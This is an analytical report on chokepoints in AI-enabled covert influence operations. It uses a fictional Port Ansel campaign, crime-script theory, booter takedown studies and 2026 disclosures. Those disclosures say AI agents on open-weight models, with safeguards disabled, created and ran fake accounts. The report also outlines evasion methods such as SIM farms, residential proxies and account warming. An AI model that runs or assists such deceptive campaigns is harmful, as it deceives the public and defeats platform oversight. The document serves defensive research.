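# Chokepoints in AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Domains, Phone Numbers, Proxies, Hosting, Accounts and Amplification

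## What an influence operation needs besides a language model

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political parties run such operations, as do private firms that sell them to clients, a trade researchers call influence for hire. Most use social media accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and websites that pose as newspapers. A language model, a program that produces fluent text on request, can now do most of the writing that used to require a staff. Every covert network in the 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used generative AI in some form.

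OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which operators mean to deceive, distort or covertly influence, but only "typically" conceal where the activity comes from. The stricter definition suits a study of what these operations need, because concealment is much of what operators have to pay for. A broadcaster that speaks under its own name doesn't need borrowed phone numbers or accounts posing as residents.

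### Propaganda, spam and fraud

Open propaganda can be as slanted and false as an influence operation, but its audience can see who is speaking. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* suggests judging operations by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and what they call on people to do. A covert operation fails on transparency even if its content is entirely accurate. The distinction is less clear when someone secretly directs what an open outlet says. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts publicly on 98.9 FM in the Central African Republic, but Anthropic traced part of its output to a Russian-speaking operator who presented the scripts as local work.

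Spam and fraud differ from influence operations because their aim is money, even when their subject is politics. During the 2016 American election, entrepreneurs in the Macedonian town of Veles ran Facebook groups and websites about American politics as a business, as Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recounts in a Carnegie Endowment guide for investigators (2022).

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, point out that anyone who wants to act online needs an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) and probably an email address or phone number. A website also needs hosting, and activity on social media needs accounts. They find that these needs are much the same whether an operation is interfering in an election or selling fake sunglasses.

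Wallis's team examined 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state in 2019. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The team hypothesized that an intermediary had bought them on the influence-for-hire market. It had no record of a sale and relied on the change of language and topic, posting times that matched working hours in Beijing, and Twitter's evidence of connections from mainland China. Meta's 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, with no clear buyer. Meta believes someone was probably storing them for later use. It classifies the case as fraud, but an account that has never posted could serve a propagandist equally well.

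### Six inputs and an invented example

Suppose a shipping company wants residents of Port Ansel, a small coastal town, to turn against a container terminal that a competitor plans to build there. It hires a two-person contractor abroad to make the opposition look local. The contractor sets up a fake local newspaper website, the *Port Ansel Gazette*, and 200 social media accounts that appear to belong to residents. A language model writes the articles and comments.

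The town and the contractor are fictional, and the operation is small by current standards. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts to a French advertising agency. It linked another network, with one fake outlet called "Malaysia Pulse" and roughly a thousand accounts, to a technology company in Istanbul.

**Domains.** The *Gazette* needs a domain, the readable address that visitors type or click. The contractor buys the right to use one, usually by the year, from a registrar, which records the sale in the central list for endings such as .com. Operators who expect platforms to block their links may also buy front domains, disposable addresses that appear in posts or ads and forward visitors to the real site.

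**Hosting.** Besides a domain name, a website needs a server, a computer that stays connected to the internet, stores its pages and sends them to visitors. Hosting companies rent out servers or space on them, and they can take a site down after receiving an abuse complaint. Some providers, known as bulletproof hosts, ignore or resist these complaints.

**Phone numbers.** Most platforms text a one-time code to anyone who opens an account, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*. The code is meant to tie each account to a genuine phone, as The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) explains. A phone gets its number through a SIM, the card or built-in chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network. The contractor does not own 200 phones, so it pays services to receive each code. These services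 rely on SIM farms, equipment that holds many SIM cards at once, which University of Cambridge researchers describe as a source of fake accounts for scammers and social bots.

**Residential proxies.** If 200 supposed residents of Port Ansel all logged in from one foreign office, their shared IP address would give them away. A proxy relays traffic under its own address. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) defines residential proxies as relays that use addresses internet providers have assigned to their customers, so the traffic appears to come from a home connection. Specialised companies sell access to these proxies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Disrupts Extensive Residential Proxy Networks* lists cybercrime, espionage and information operations among the uses of one such network.

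**Accounts.** The contractor can open the 200 accounts itself or buy them from account farms, which produce them in bulk. A new profile that talks only about a container terminal looks odd, so operators first run each account innocuously for a time to make it look genuine, a practice called account warming. The Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report had built-in software for this.

**Amplification.** An operation needs a way to get its material to real people, because accounts that talk only to each other persuade nobody. Platforms sell advertising, and influencers take payment to mention the material to their followers. Other firms sell likes and comments, which can lead a platform's ranking system to show a post more widely. Other amplification can't simply be bought, because it depends on whether real residents share an article or real reporters quote it.

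An operation may skip some of these. A radio station with a licence and listeners has little use for 200 invented residents. Nimmo and Hutchins call their ten-step model modular because not every operation uses every step. The *Gazette* needs all six because it starts with no audience and no name of its own.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation got. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020 and explained it further in the Carnegie Endowment guide. It is based on how many communities see the content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities as well as social networks. The real cases below are Nimmo's.

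| Category | What has happened | In Port Ansel | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | The 200 accounts use one network and repost only each other | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only one another |
| Two | Several platforms but no spread beyond the first community, or one platform and several communities | The accounts post *Gazette* articles on three networks and no resident shares them | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, put forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, typically without engagement |
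| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Parents' groups and angling clubs pass the articles around on two networks | Influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A regional paper quotes three "residents" who do not exist | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from a Russian troll farm in a 2017 article |
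| Five | A celebrity amplifies it | A candidate for parliament repeats a *Gazette* story at a rally | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | It affects policy or events directly, or poses a credible risk of doing so | The council suspends the terminal's permit over a false report | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

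Celebrities rank above newspapers because a politician who repeats a claim tends to set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can bring it to people who never read the news. Nimmo applies the categories to single moments as well as whole campaigns, since a long operation's reach rises and falls. Secondary Infektion stayed in Category Two almost throughout but reached Category Five once. For a Category Three operation, Nimmo suggests that investigators may do best to tell the platforms before the public, because publicity could push it into Category Four.

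The scale measures potential impact, because content that many people see may still not persuade them. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic rated it Category Two because nothing suggested that it had spread beyond its own sites and accounts. OpenAI rated a cluster that stayed on one platform Category One. Teams also apply the categories with some latitude. Anthropic placed a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms. It found no evidence of a wider audience, so the operation looks closer to Category Two on Nimmo's wording.

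The scale can mislead when an operation does not want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality and fits poorly where operators build relationships inside a community. If the shipping company cared only about the nine councillors who vote on the permit, it could succeed without leaving Category Two by using a few accounts to build trust slowly in the right local group.

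### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta enforces against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities. Like other platforms, it does not enforce against "influence operations" as such. It judges the accounts by their behaviour rather than the content they post. Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if genuine people had posted it.

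At that time Meta treated financially motivated spam and fake engagement as a lesser category, with penalties that ranged from warnings and reduced distribution to removal. When a coordinated network relied on fake accounts, Meta removed everything directly involved, including any genuine accounts that took part. For foreign or government operations, it promised to remove every property connected to the people and organisations behind them.

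Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, now reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has deleted an earlier requirement, still visible in the policy's change log, that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Read literally, the rule could now cover a well-organised scam ring, though Meta's 2026 report keeps scams in a separate chapter. Meta also removed the category for government interference but kept the one for foreign interference, which applies when the operators and their audience are in different countries.

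Meta takes down the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved in an influence operation, along with any ads they ran. It then watches for the same operators to return. By its own count, it has removed hundreds of these networks, which came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135.

If the Port Ansel accounts were on Facebook, they would break Meta's rule even if every article about the terminal were true. The case would count as foreign interference because the contractor works from abroad. A genuine residents' group that the accounts had joined could stay on Facebook. The *Gazette* would also stay online, because Meta's policy covers only Meta's services. After Meta removed the accounts, the contractor would still have its domain, server, and suppliers of phone numbers and home internet connections, and it could start creating another 200 accounts the same afternoon.

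### Which input is hardest to replace?

Labour limited earlier influence operations. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues observe in *IO Factory* (2026) that bots were repetitive and poor at conversation, while human operators wrote more plausible material but were slow and expensive. Language models have made fluent, tailored text inexpensive. An AI company can ban an operator it catches, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. An operator can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it privately where its developer cannot switch it off.

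AI is now making labour cheaper for tasks other than writing. AI agents, systems built on a language model that operate software and complete multi-step tasks with little human input, have begun to run parts of real campaigns. An agent can fill in a domain registrar's form, but the registrar still has to accept the order. It can open an account only if a phone number receives the verification code. Each of the other inputs also depends on a seller or gatekeeper who could refuse, and who may be easy or hard to do without. A step is a chokepoint if an operation cannot skip it and the supply behind it is concentrated and slow or costly to replace. If text is now nearly free, which of the other inputs comes closest to being a chokepoint?

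## How crime scripts are used to find a chokepoint

Criminologists have long asked which step in a burglary or car theft would be easiest for someone else to prevent. One of their tools is the crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders commit a type of crime and what they need at each step. A script for an influence operation shows where the operator depends on an outside supplier. Judging whether losing that supplier would matter also requires evidence of what offenders do when someone blocks them.

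### Crime scripts

Crime scripts are based on an idea from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued in 1977 that people handle familiar situations by following a remembered sequence of actions. In a restaurant, they enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish's 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* applied this idea to crime. A crime script consists of scenes, each with its own actions, cast, props and location. The props include facilitators, which are tools such as guns or cars that help the offender carry out the crime. In an influence operation, phone numbers and servers are facilitators, and the cast includes residents who share an article without knowing who wrote it.

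Cornish wanted analysts to look at the whole sequence because people who deal with a crime professionally tend to know only part of it. Police who investigate car theft, for example, may study how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps with detection, but collect less information that would help prevent the theft. Similarly, staff at social media companies can examine accounts on their own service but seldom see the sale of the phone numbers used to register them.

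In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) use the term "pinch points" for places where prevention could work. These can come well before the crime, as when an offender obtains false identity papers, or after it, as when a thief sells the stolen goods. The method is inherently difficult because offenders improvise. Ekblom and Gill calculate that a script with ten decisions and three options at each has nearly 60,000 variations. Cornish therefore advised analysts to begin with one specific instance and generalise slowly. Stealing a car for a joyride calls for different steps, and different prevention, from stealing one for export.

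### The five aims of situational prevention

The measures to use at those points come from situational crime prevention, which Ronald Clarke and colleagues developed from the 1970s. Its practitioners change the circumstances in which people offend instead of trying to reform offenders, so they don't need to know in advance who the offenders are. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) groups 25 techniques under five aims: increase the effort, increase the risk, reduce the reward, reduce provocations and remove excuses.

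In Port Ansel, a social media platform would increase the contractor's effort by refusing phone numbers already linked to suspicious accounts. It would increase the contractor's risk by asking advertisers to prove their identity, since the contractor would have to expose a real person or forge a document. It would reduce the contractor's reward by ignoring bought likes when it ranks posts.

In this classification, provocations include anything in a situation that prompts or pressures someone to offend, such as other people's example. Investigators who announce a takedown can leave out the operators' boasts and working methods so that their report doesn't encourage or instruct the next contractor. Excuses matter most to people who consider themselves law-abiding. For example, staff at an advertising agency may regard inventing residents as ordinary marketing. A trade association could remove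 that excuse by forbidding its members to pose as members of the public.

Cornish and Clarke added to their list after the psychologist Richard Wortley argued that situations can create a motive as well as an opportunity. They accepted many of Wortley's techniques but doubted that these would stop committed offenders. By default, they assume a "predatory offender" who is ready to offend and weighs only effort, risk and reward. A contractor paid to create fake residents is much closer to that model than to a beginner with scruples, so the search for chokepoints mostly concerns effort and, to a lesser extent, risk and reward.

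### A script for Port Ansel

The table sets out the campaign against the container terminal as a script. Many steps have more than one possible supplier. The value of each candidate intervention depends on how easily the contractor could work around it.

| Step | Resource needed | Supplier | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the job | A client, money and a way to transfer it | The shipping company; a bank or payment firm | A law makes clients disclose paid campaigning; the payment firm closes the contractor's account |
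| 2. Write articles and invent residents | A language model | An AI company, or an open-weight model on the contractor's own hardware | The AI company bans the customer; nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| 3. Name the *Gazette* | A domain | A registrar, which depends on the registry for that ending | The registrar or registry suspends the name |
| 4. Put the site online | A server | A hosting company and the networks that connect it | The host removes the site; networks stop carrying a host that ignores complaints |
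| 5. Receive verification codes | About 200 phone numbers | A code-receiving service that runs SIM farms | Mobile operators cancel the SIMs; platforms refuse the numbers |
| 6. Appear to connect from the right place | Home internet addresses | A residential proxy company | The company checks its customers; courts and technology firms dismantle abusive networks |
| 7. Obtain the accounts | 200 profiles | The platform, or an account farm | The platform limits sign-ups and removes accounts made in bulk |
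| 8. Warm the accounts | Weeks of harmless posts | The contractor's staff or software | The platform links the accounts to one another before they mention the terminal |
| 9. Reach residents | Advertising, paid influencers, access to local groups, press coverage | Platforms, influencers, group moderators, reporters | Platforms check advertisers; moderators vet new members; a reporter asks to meet the "resident" |
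| 10. Replace what others remove | Spare accounts and a second domain | The same suppliers | Suppliers tell one another about the customer |
| 11. Prove success and collect the fee | Figures for views, likes and shares | Platforms, which publish the counts | Platforms delete fake engagement from the totals |

Eight of the eleven steps come before the contractor tries to reach a resident, but the contractor need not perform them all itself. For example, it could buy finished accounts instead of obtaining phone numbers. The account farm would then need the numbers and would presumably charge for them. Whether an input is necessary therefore depends on the whole supply chain, including the parts the operator never sees.

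The choice of rows also depends on who writes the script. Dehghanniri's *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts* compared 21 scripts of the same filmed robbery and found that they covered the main stages but varied greatly in completeness. In its experiment on bank card theft, people who knew what their script was for tended to select details that suited the purpose and ignore others. Someone writing a script to find suppliers will notice registrars and may overlook the local grievance that made residents receptive. Dehghanniri and Borrion's *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* found 83 studies with details of how to build a script, but none explicitly assessed the finished product.

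### The Online Operations Kill Chain and DISARM

Investigators of influence operations have their own step-by-step models. The Online Operations Kill Chain, by Nimmo and Hutchins, has ten phases: acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement (posting material and hoping that somebody finds it), targeted engagement, compromising assets (taking over other people's accounts or information) and enabling longevity (trying to survive a takedown).

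The model helps investigators detect operations early and compare them. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine a team that notices fake accounts with an unusual email provider and computer-generated profile pictures. The team can search for that combination and remove other accounts before they post. If it shares the finding in the model's terms, colleagues at another company can check for the same pattern. The model can also describe operations in which one operator combines hacking with propaganda, because its phases apply to both.

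DISARM, which grew out of an earlier framework called AMITT, has a similar purpose. It is an open catalogue of the techniques that operators use, with a companion list of countermeasures. One AMITT entry is creating fake social media profiles, pages and groups. Shared labels let organisations recognise when they are describing the same behaviour, and defenders can find responses in the list of countermeasures that they had not considered.

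A regulator can't use either Nimmo and Hutchins's model or DISARM to work out where enforcement spending would cause the most disruption. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, so it leaves out market facts such as prices, the number of competing sellers and how long a replacement takes. Almost everything the Port Ansel contractor buys would also fall into the model's first two phases, which would group a domain that takes an hour to replace with an account that takes months. DISARM's entries omit prices and replacement times too. A crime script doesn't rank interventions either, but its supplier column shows what an analyst would need to investigate to rank them.

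### What happens after someone blocks a step

An offender who meets an obstacle may change the time, place, method, target or supplier, which criminologists call displacement. Cornish gives a reason to expect this by comparing offenders with restaurant diners. The restaurant's staff want the diner's script to succeed, but an offender works in a hostile setting and learns to keep alternatives ready. A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or methods it targets, which is called diffusion of benefits. For example, thieves who hear about new cameras in one car park may avoid nearby car parks too.

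Reviews of situational measures have found that they often do not displace crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations containing 574 observations of what happened around or after a measure. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented.

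Most such evaluations concern physical crime. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets, while an online operator can sometimes change suppliers without moving. The trade in paid denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison. These attacks flood a server or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell them from a few dollars a month, often to young people who want to disrupt an opponent's online game. Like the *Gazette*, a booter needs a domain, hosting and some way for people to find it.

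### The booter takedowns

In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters, which are DDoS-for-hire services. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the effect in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic records from two internet providers and an internet exchange, where networks connect to one another. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers, called reflectors, that send much larger replies to the victim. Traffic to the reflectors fell immediately after the seizure, but the attack traffic reaching victims and the number of attacks did not change significantly. One seized booter soon reappeared under a new domain.

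*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used booters' own attack counts and decoy reflectors that record attempts to use them, and found a significant fall in attacks that lasted a few weeks. The decoys sit on the same side of the attack as the reflector traffic that Kopp and colleagues saw decline, so the two results may be less contradictory than they look.

American, British and Dutch police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, seizing 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police by monitoring, testing and ranking booters, which gave them unusual access. They logged visits to the seized addresses, recorded the attack counters of 207 booters every Monday, and obtained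 three other sets of attack records. For each set, they built a regression model of two years of weekly counts to estimate how far the figures departed from the usual trend and seasonal pattern.

| Source of the weekly count | Before December 2022 | After the seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy reflectors | about 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy reflectors | about 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Alerts from NETSCOUT, a network security company (reflection-type attacks) | about 100,000 | 70,000 |
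| Booters' own counters | about 55 million | 45 million |

All four falls were statistically significant. Vu and colleagues estimated the overall reduction at 20 to 40 percent and found that it lasted at most about six weeks. That estimate may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources had also shown a significant drop the previous December, when there was no takedown. None of the sources showed a significant change after the May seizures.

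Domains were easy to replace. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, in a median of 42 hours. The nine booters that lost domains both times typically had a site working within an hour of registering its new name. Some operators also changed registrar. Namecheap, an American registrar, had registered 82 percent of the domains police seized in December but 54 percent of those seized in May, although the second figure is based on only 13 domains.

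Customers were harder to recover, and the replacement sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. Attack numbers still rebounded, because new small booters opened and the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations. The operations also had some benefits beyond the sites they targeted. A major directory of booters closed itself down after the December seizures, and users of a popular hacking forum expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier.

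A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped. A standing measure, such as a check at registration, has an advantage over a raid because it keeps working for as long as someone maintains it.

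The comparison with influence operations is imperfect. A booter that loses its domain must reach its subscribers again, and some of them leave. The *Gazette* has no subscribers, so a new domain would restore most of what it had unless residents had already begun to read it. Booters also have many casual customers whom a police notice can scare off, whereas the shipping company chose its contractor deliberately.

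### Disrupt, displace, deter

Innes (2020), a police researcher at Cardiff University, argues in *Using Criminology to Counter Influence Operations* that a temporary effect can still be useful. The paper proposes that governments and platforms borrow three aims from policing. Disruption makes operating difficult or expensive enough that the operator acts less often or on a smaller scale. Displacement pushes the activity into a time, place or form that is easier to manage. Deterrence dissuades the same offender from repeating the act, or other people from trying it.

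Timing is central to the argument. Innes recommends that platforms sometimes leave a network alone after discovering it, map its connections, remove it shortly before an election, and strike again if it tries to rebuild. During the 2018 US midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly acted against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Critics called the operation more an annoyance than a deterrent, but Innes considers a pause in interference during a sensitive period an important victory, even if the interference later resumes.

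The six-week effect of the December 2022 seizures fits this reasoning, since six weeks would cover the end of many election campaigns. The May seizures show the risk of repeating a strike, because the operators were ready and attacks continued. Delay also means that real people go on reading the material while a platform watches. Innes acknowledges that this requires difficult ethical judgments, which is one reason for proposing an independent centre to make them.

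Innes is less optimistic about deterrence. Operations kept appearing in more countries despite regular account removals, so the removals were evidently not discouraging others. One proposal is to temporarily suspend accounts that repeatedly repost known disinformation. In Port Ansel, that might slow the *Gazette*'s spread, but it would also punish residents who had shared its articles in good faith.

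### Five questions for a possible chokepoint

The following test applies to any row of the Port Ansel script. It combines ideas from these strands of research, but it does not appear in this form in any of the works described here.

1. **Is the input necessary?** Cornish's method answers this by tracing the whole sequence. An input passes if operators cannot skip it and cannot pass the need to a supplier who skips it. It may be necessary for one purpose only. A contractor who wants to influence nine councillors can do without advertising, but not without some means of contacting them.

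2. **Is supply concentrated?** A few large suppliers make a manageable target, and economies of scale often produce them. Among the seized booters that sold attack capacity to others, ten accounted for 97 percent of the recorded requests. Studies of email spam found a similar bottleneck among the banks that processed its payments. Concentration among today's sellers is not enough if newcomers can easily enter, as small booters did in 2023.

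3. **Is replacement slow or costly?** The relevant replacement is one that works equally well. A booter could replace its domain in hours but not its visitors. For the *Gazette*, the comparable loss might be an account that a parents' group had come to trust.

4. **What does it cost legitimate users?** Situational measures constrain everyone who passes through, including people who would never offend. A stricter phone check may exclude residents who share a phone, and a hasty registrar may suspend a genuine newspaper. The number of honest users affected matters, as does how quickly they can get a mistake corrected.

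5. **Can an AI agent find a substitute?** Much of the friction in these markets is tedious work: comparing sellers, filling in forms, restoring a site. In their presentation of the booter research, Collier and colleagues suggested targeting the people who manage booters' servers, because the work takes some skill and is dull and low in status. An agent that did this work would weaken that chokepoint. It could also try one path after another through a script with thousands of variations, where a person might give up after three. An agent cannot, however, buy what nobody will sell, or give an account created this morning a five-year history.

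The language model nearly passes the test's first question, because a large operation that wants fluent text cheaply now needs one, and a handful of companies offer the best models. But it fails the third, because an open-weight model is a ready replacement and is good enough for writing comments about a port.

The answers may conflict. An intervention that honest users barely notice may be worth making even if it delays operators by only a week, while one that shuts out thousands of genuine customers needs a much larger effect to be justified. The fifth question also needs to be revisited as agents improve, because the booter studies measured how quickly people rather than agents recovered.

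### Operators with a government behind them

Situational prevention grew out of work on ordinary crime, and its relevance to states is debatable. A good lock may make a joyrider give up on a car, but an intelligence service with salaried staff will not abandon a campaign because the price of phone numbers has doubled.

The booter evidence gives some support to this view of deterrence. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only operators who are weakly committed to the business. But situational prevention does not depend on changing offenders' minds. Cornish and Clarke assume by default that the offender is already determined, and they aim to make the attempt fail or achieve less. For example, a state may still want to influence the Port Ansel vote, but accounts that go live the day after the vote cannot help it do so.

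States buy from the same markets as everyone else. Nimmo and Hutchins report that Russian military intelligence leased servers in the United States and Malaysia, and obtained ordinary email, cloud and link-shortening accounts, for its 2016 operation against Hillary Clinton's campaign. The companies that provided these services could in principle have refused. When a government hires a contractor, small costs matter more, because they reduce the contractor's profit or raise the price of the next job.

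A well-funded operator, though, can often buy replacements for what it loses. After Meta blocked the first fake news domains of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European newspapers, the operators created hundreds more to redirect readers to the same sites. Money helps less when a replacement takes time to prepare, such as an account that needs months of believable history. Even then, a state can build a reserve in advance. The dormant accounts Meta found in Pakistan show how large such a reserve can be. An intervention against such an operator has to reach the reserve as well as the accounts in use.

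## What AI agents have done in real influence operations

Most public evidence that AI agents have run a real influence campaign dates from August and September 2026. It comes from a newspaper investigation that relies heavily on unnamed officials, from reports by Meta and Anthropic, and from an Israeli company that admits running the agents but denies running a campaign.

### The campaigns disclosed in September 2026

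Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. A longer version of the article, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

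The Iranian accounts, active in the first half of 2026, posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. They shared memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

Meta appears to describe the same network in its August report. The company removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators in Iran posed as Americans, such as students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego or Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The two descriptions share a target audience, a style of persona and the tagging of journalists and politicians, and they give almost exactly the same number of followers.

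Meta made a more modest claim, that AI generated some of the content, and did not mention agents in this case. It estimated the network's reach as "moderate" and described engagement as "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The operators messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. One or two people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size does not show that agents ran it. The operators may also have run accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta's count would not include.

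Much less is public about the Chinese campaign. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), officials said it experimented with the same combination of agents and open-weight models.

Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye, the only Israeli company named, in 2023. A US security official told The New York Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts commented on Israel's upcoming national election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

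IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, for defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to better detect that misuse. According to Sellek's figures in the Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. The agents used those to post comments meant to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Meta says it detected and removed most of the accounts.

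The operators may have had the agents post on both sides of the election as a test, to inflame the argument, or as a demonstration for future clients. Whatever the purpose, the agents were commenting on an ongoing debate before a real vote.

Sellek and the US official also disagree about where the accounts came from. The official said agents created them, and Meta described an effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms. Sellek said IntelEye bought them. If Sellek is right, the agents took over accounts someone else had made, and nine out of ten were useless. The supply of working accounts would then have limited the experiment more than the model's ability did.

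The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) mentions the second Israeli company without naming it. Meta's August report also describes an Israeli influence-for-hire network, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. This network should not be confused with IntelEye's, because Meta names no company and the network's targets included France, Britain, Togo and Iran but not Israel.

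### How much the agents did on their own

| Campaign | Scale | What a named company confirms | What rests on unnamed officials and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, aimed at Americans | 35 accounts on Meta's services, about 79,400 followers | Meta: operators in Iran, false American personas, some AI-made content | Agents opened and ran the accounts; the state backed the campaign |
| Chinese | Officials gave few details | None reported | Agents ran on open-weight models; the state backed the campaign |
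| IntelEye, about Israel's election | Thousands of accounts (officials); about 1,000 working accounts (IntelEye) | IntelEye: agents controlled accounts that it had bought. Meta: it removed most of the accounts | Agents created the accounts themselves |

The strongest claim, that agents handled every stage from opening accounts to coordinating messages, comes from US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. They may have seen intelligence that supports it, but outsiders cannot verify the claim. Even if they are right, a person presumably chose the audience and the aim, and the officials' phrase "minimal human interaction" allows for someone stepping in when a platform rejected a sign-up.

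Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. This is compatible with the newspaper's account, because 35 accounts are not a large deployment and IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer, after the months that Meta's report mainly covers. Meta's statement suggests that agents were still unusual among the networks it was catching.

People with knowledge of these early campaigns called them crude, but later ones may be less so. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". He expects agent-led campaigns to become more common.

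Some highly automated operations do not use agents. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program that repeatedly asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them on YouTube months ahead. The operation, which Anthropic describes as semi-autonomous, produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Such a program only repeats fixed steps, so if YouTube closed the channel, the operator would have to notice and set up another, whereas an agent could try to do so itself. This ability to recover matters most for finding chokepoints, but the September reporting contains little evidence about it.

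### Three trends in Meta's takedowns

Meta's August report describes three changes in how operators use AI. The first is what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas". Operators used to generate little more than a profile picture, but now they may also generate videos of the invented person speaking, a biography, and research articles that support the biography. A Russian network that invented a think tank gave its fictional analysts all of these. In Port Ansel, a fake angler could have a face and a voice, and a reporter who looked up the profile would find that the details matched.

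The second change is that operators have built AI into automated production systems. The Israeli for-hire network connected its software to an AI company's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Clusters of simple automated accounts then posted comments tailored to each post, which inflated engagement on the network's main accounts. The New York Times quoted Meta's remarks about this trend in its article on agents, but automated commenting does not require an agent.

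Meta found AI-generated video in Russian, Iranian and commercial operations, including talking heads, animations and advertisements. One network targeted Armenia's June 2026 election on behalf of ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. Its videos showed invented people who looked the same as in their profile pictures, a match that would previously have taken considerable manual work. Meta's analysts could still use forensic analysis to identify most of the AI video they reviewed.

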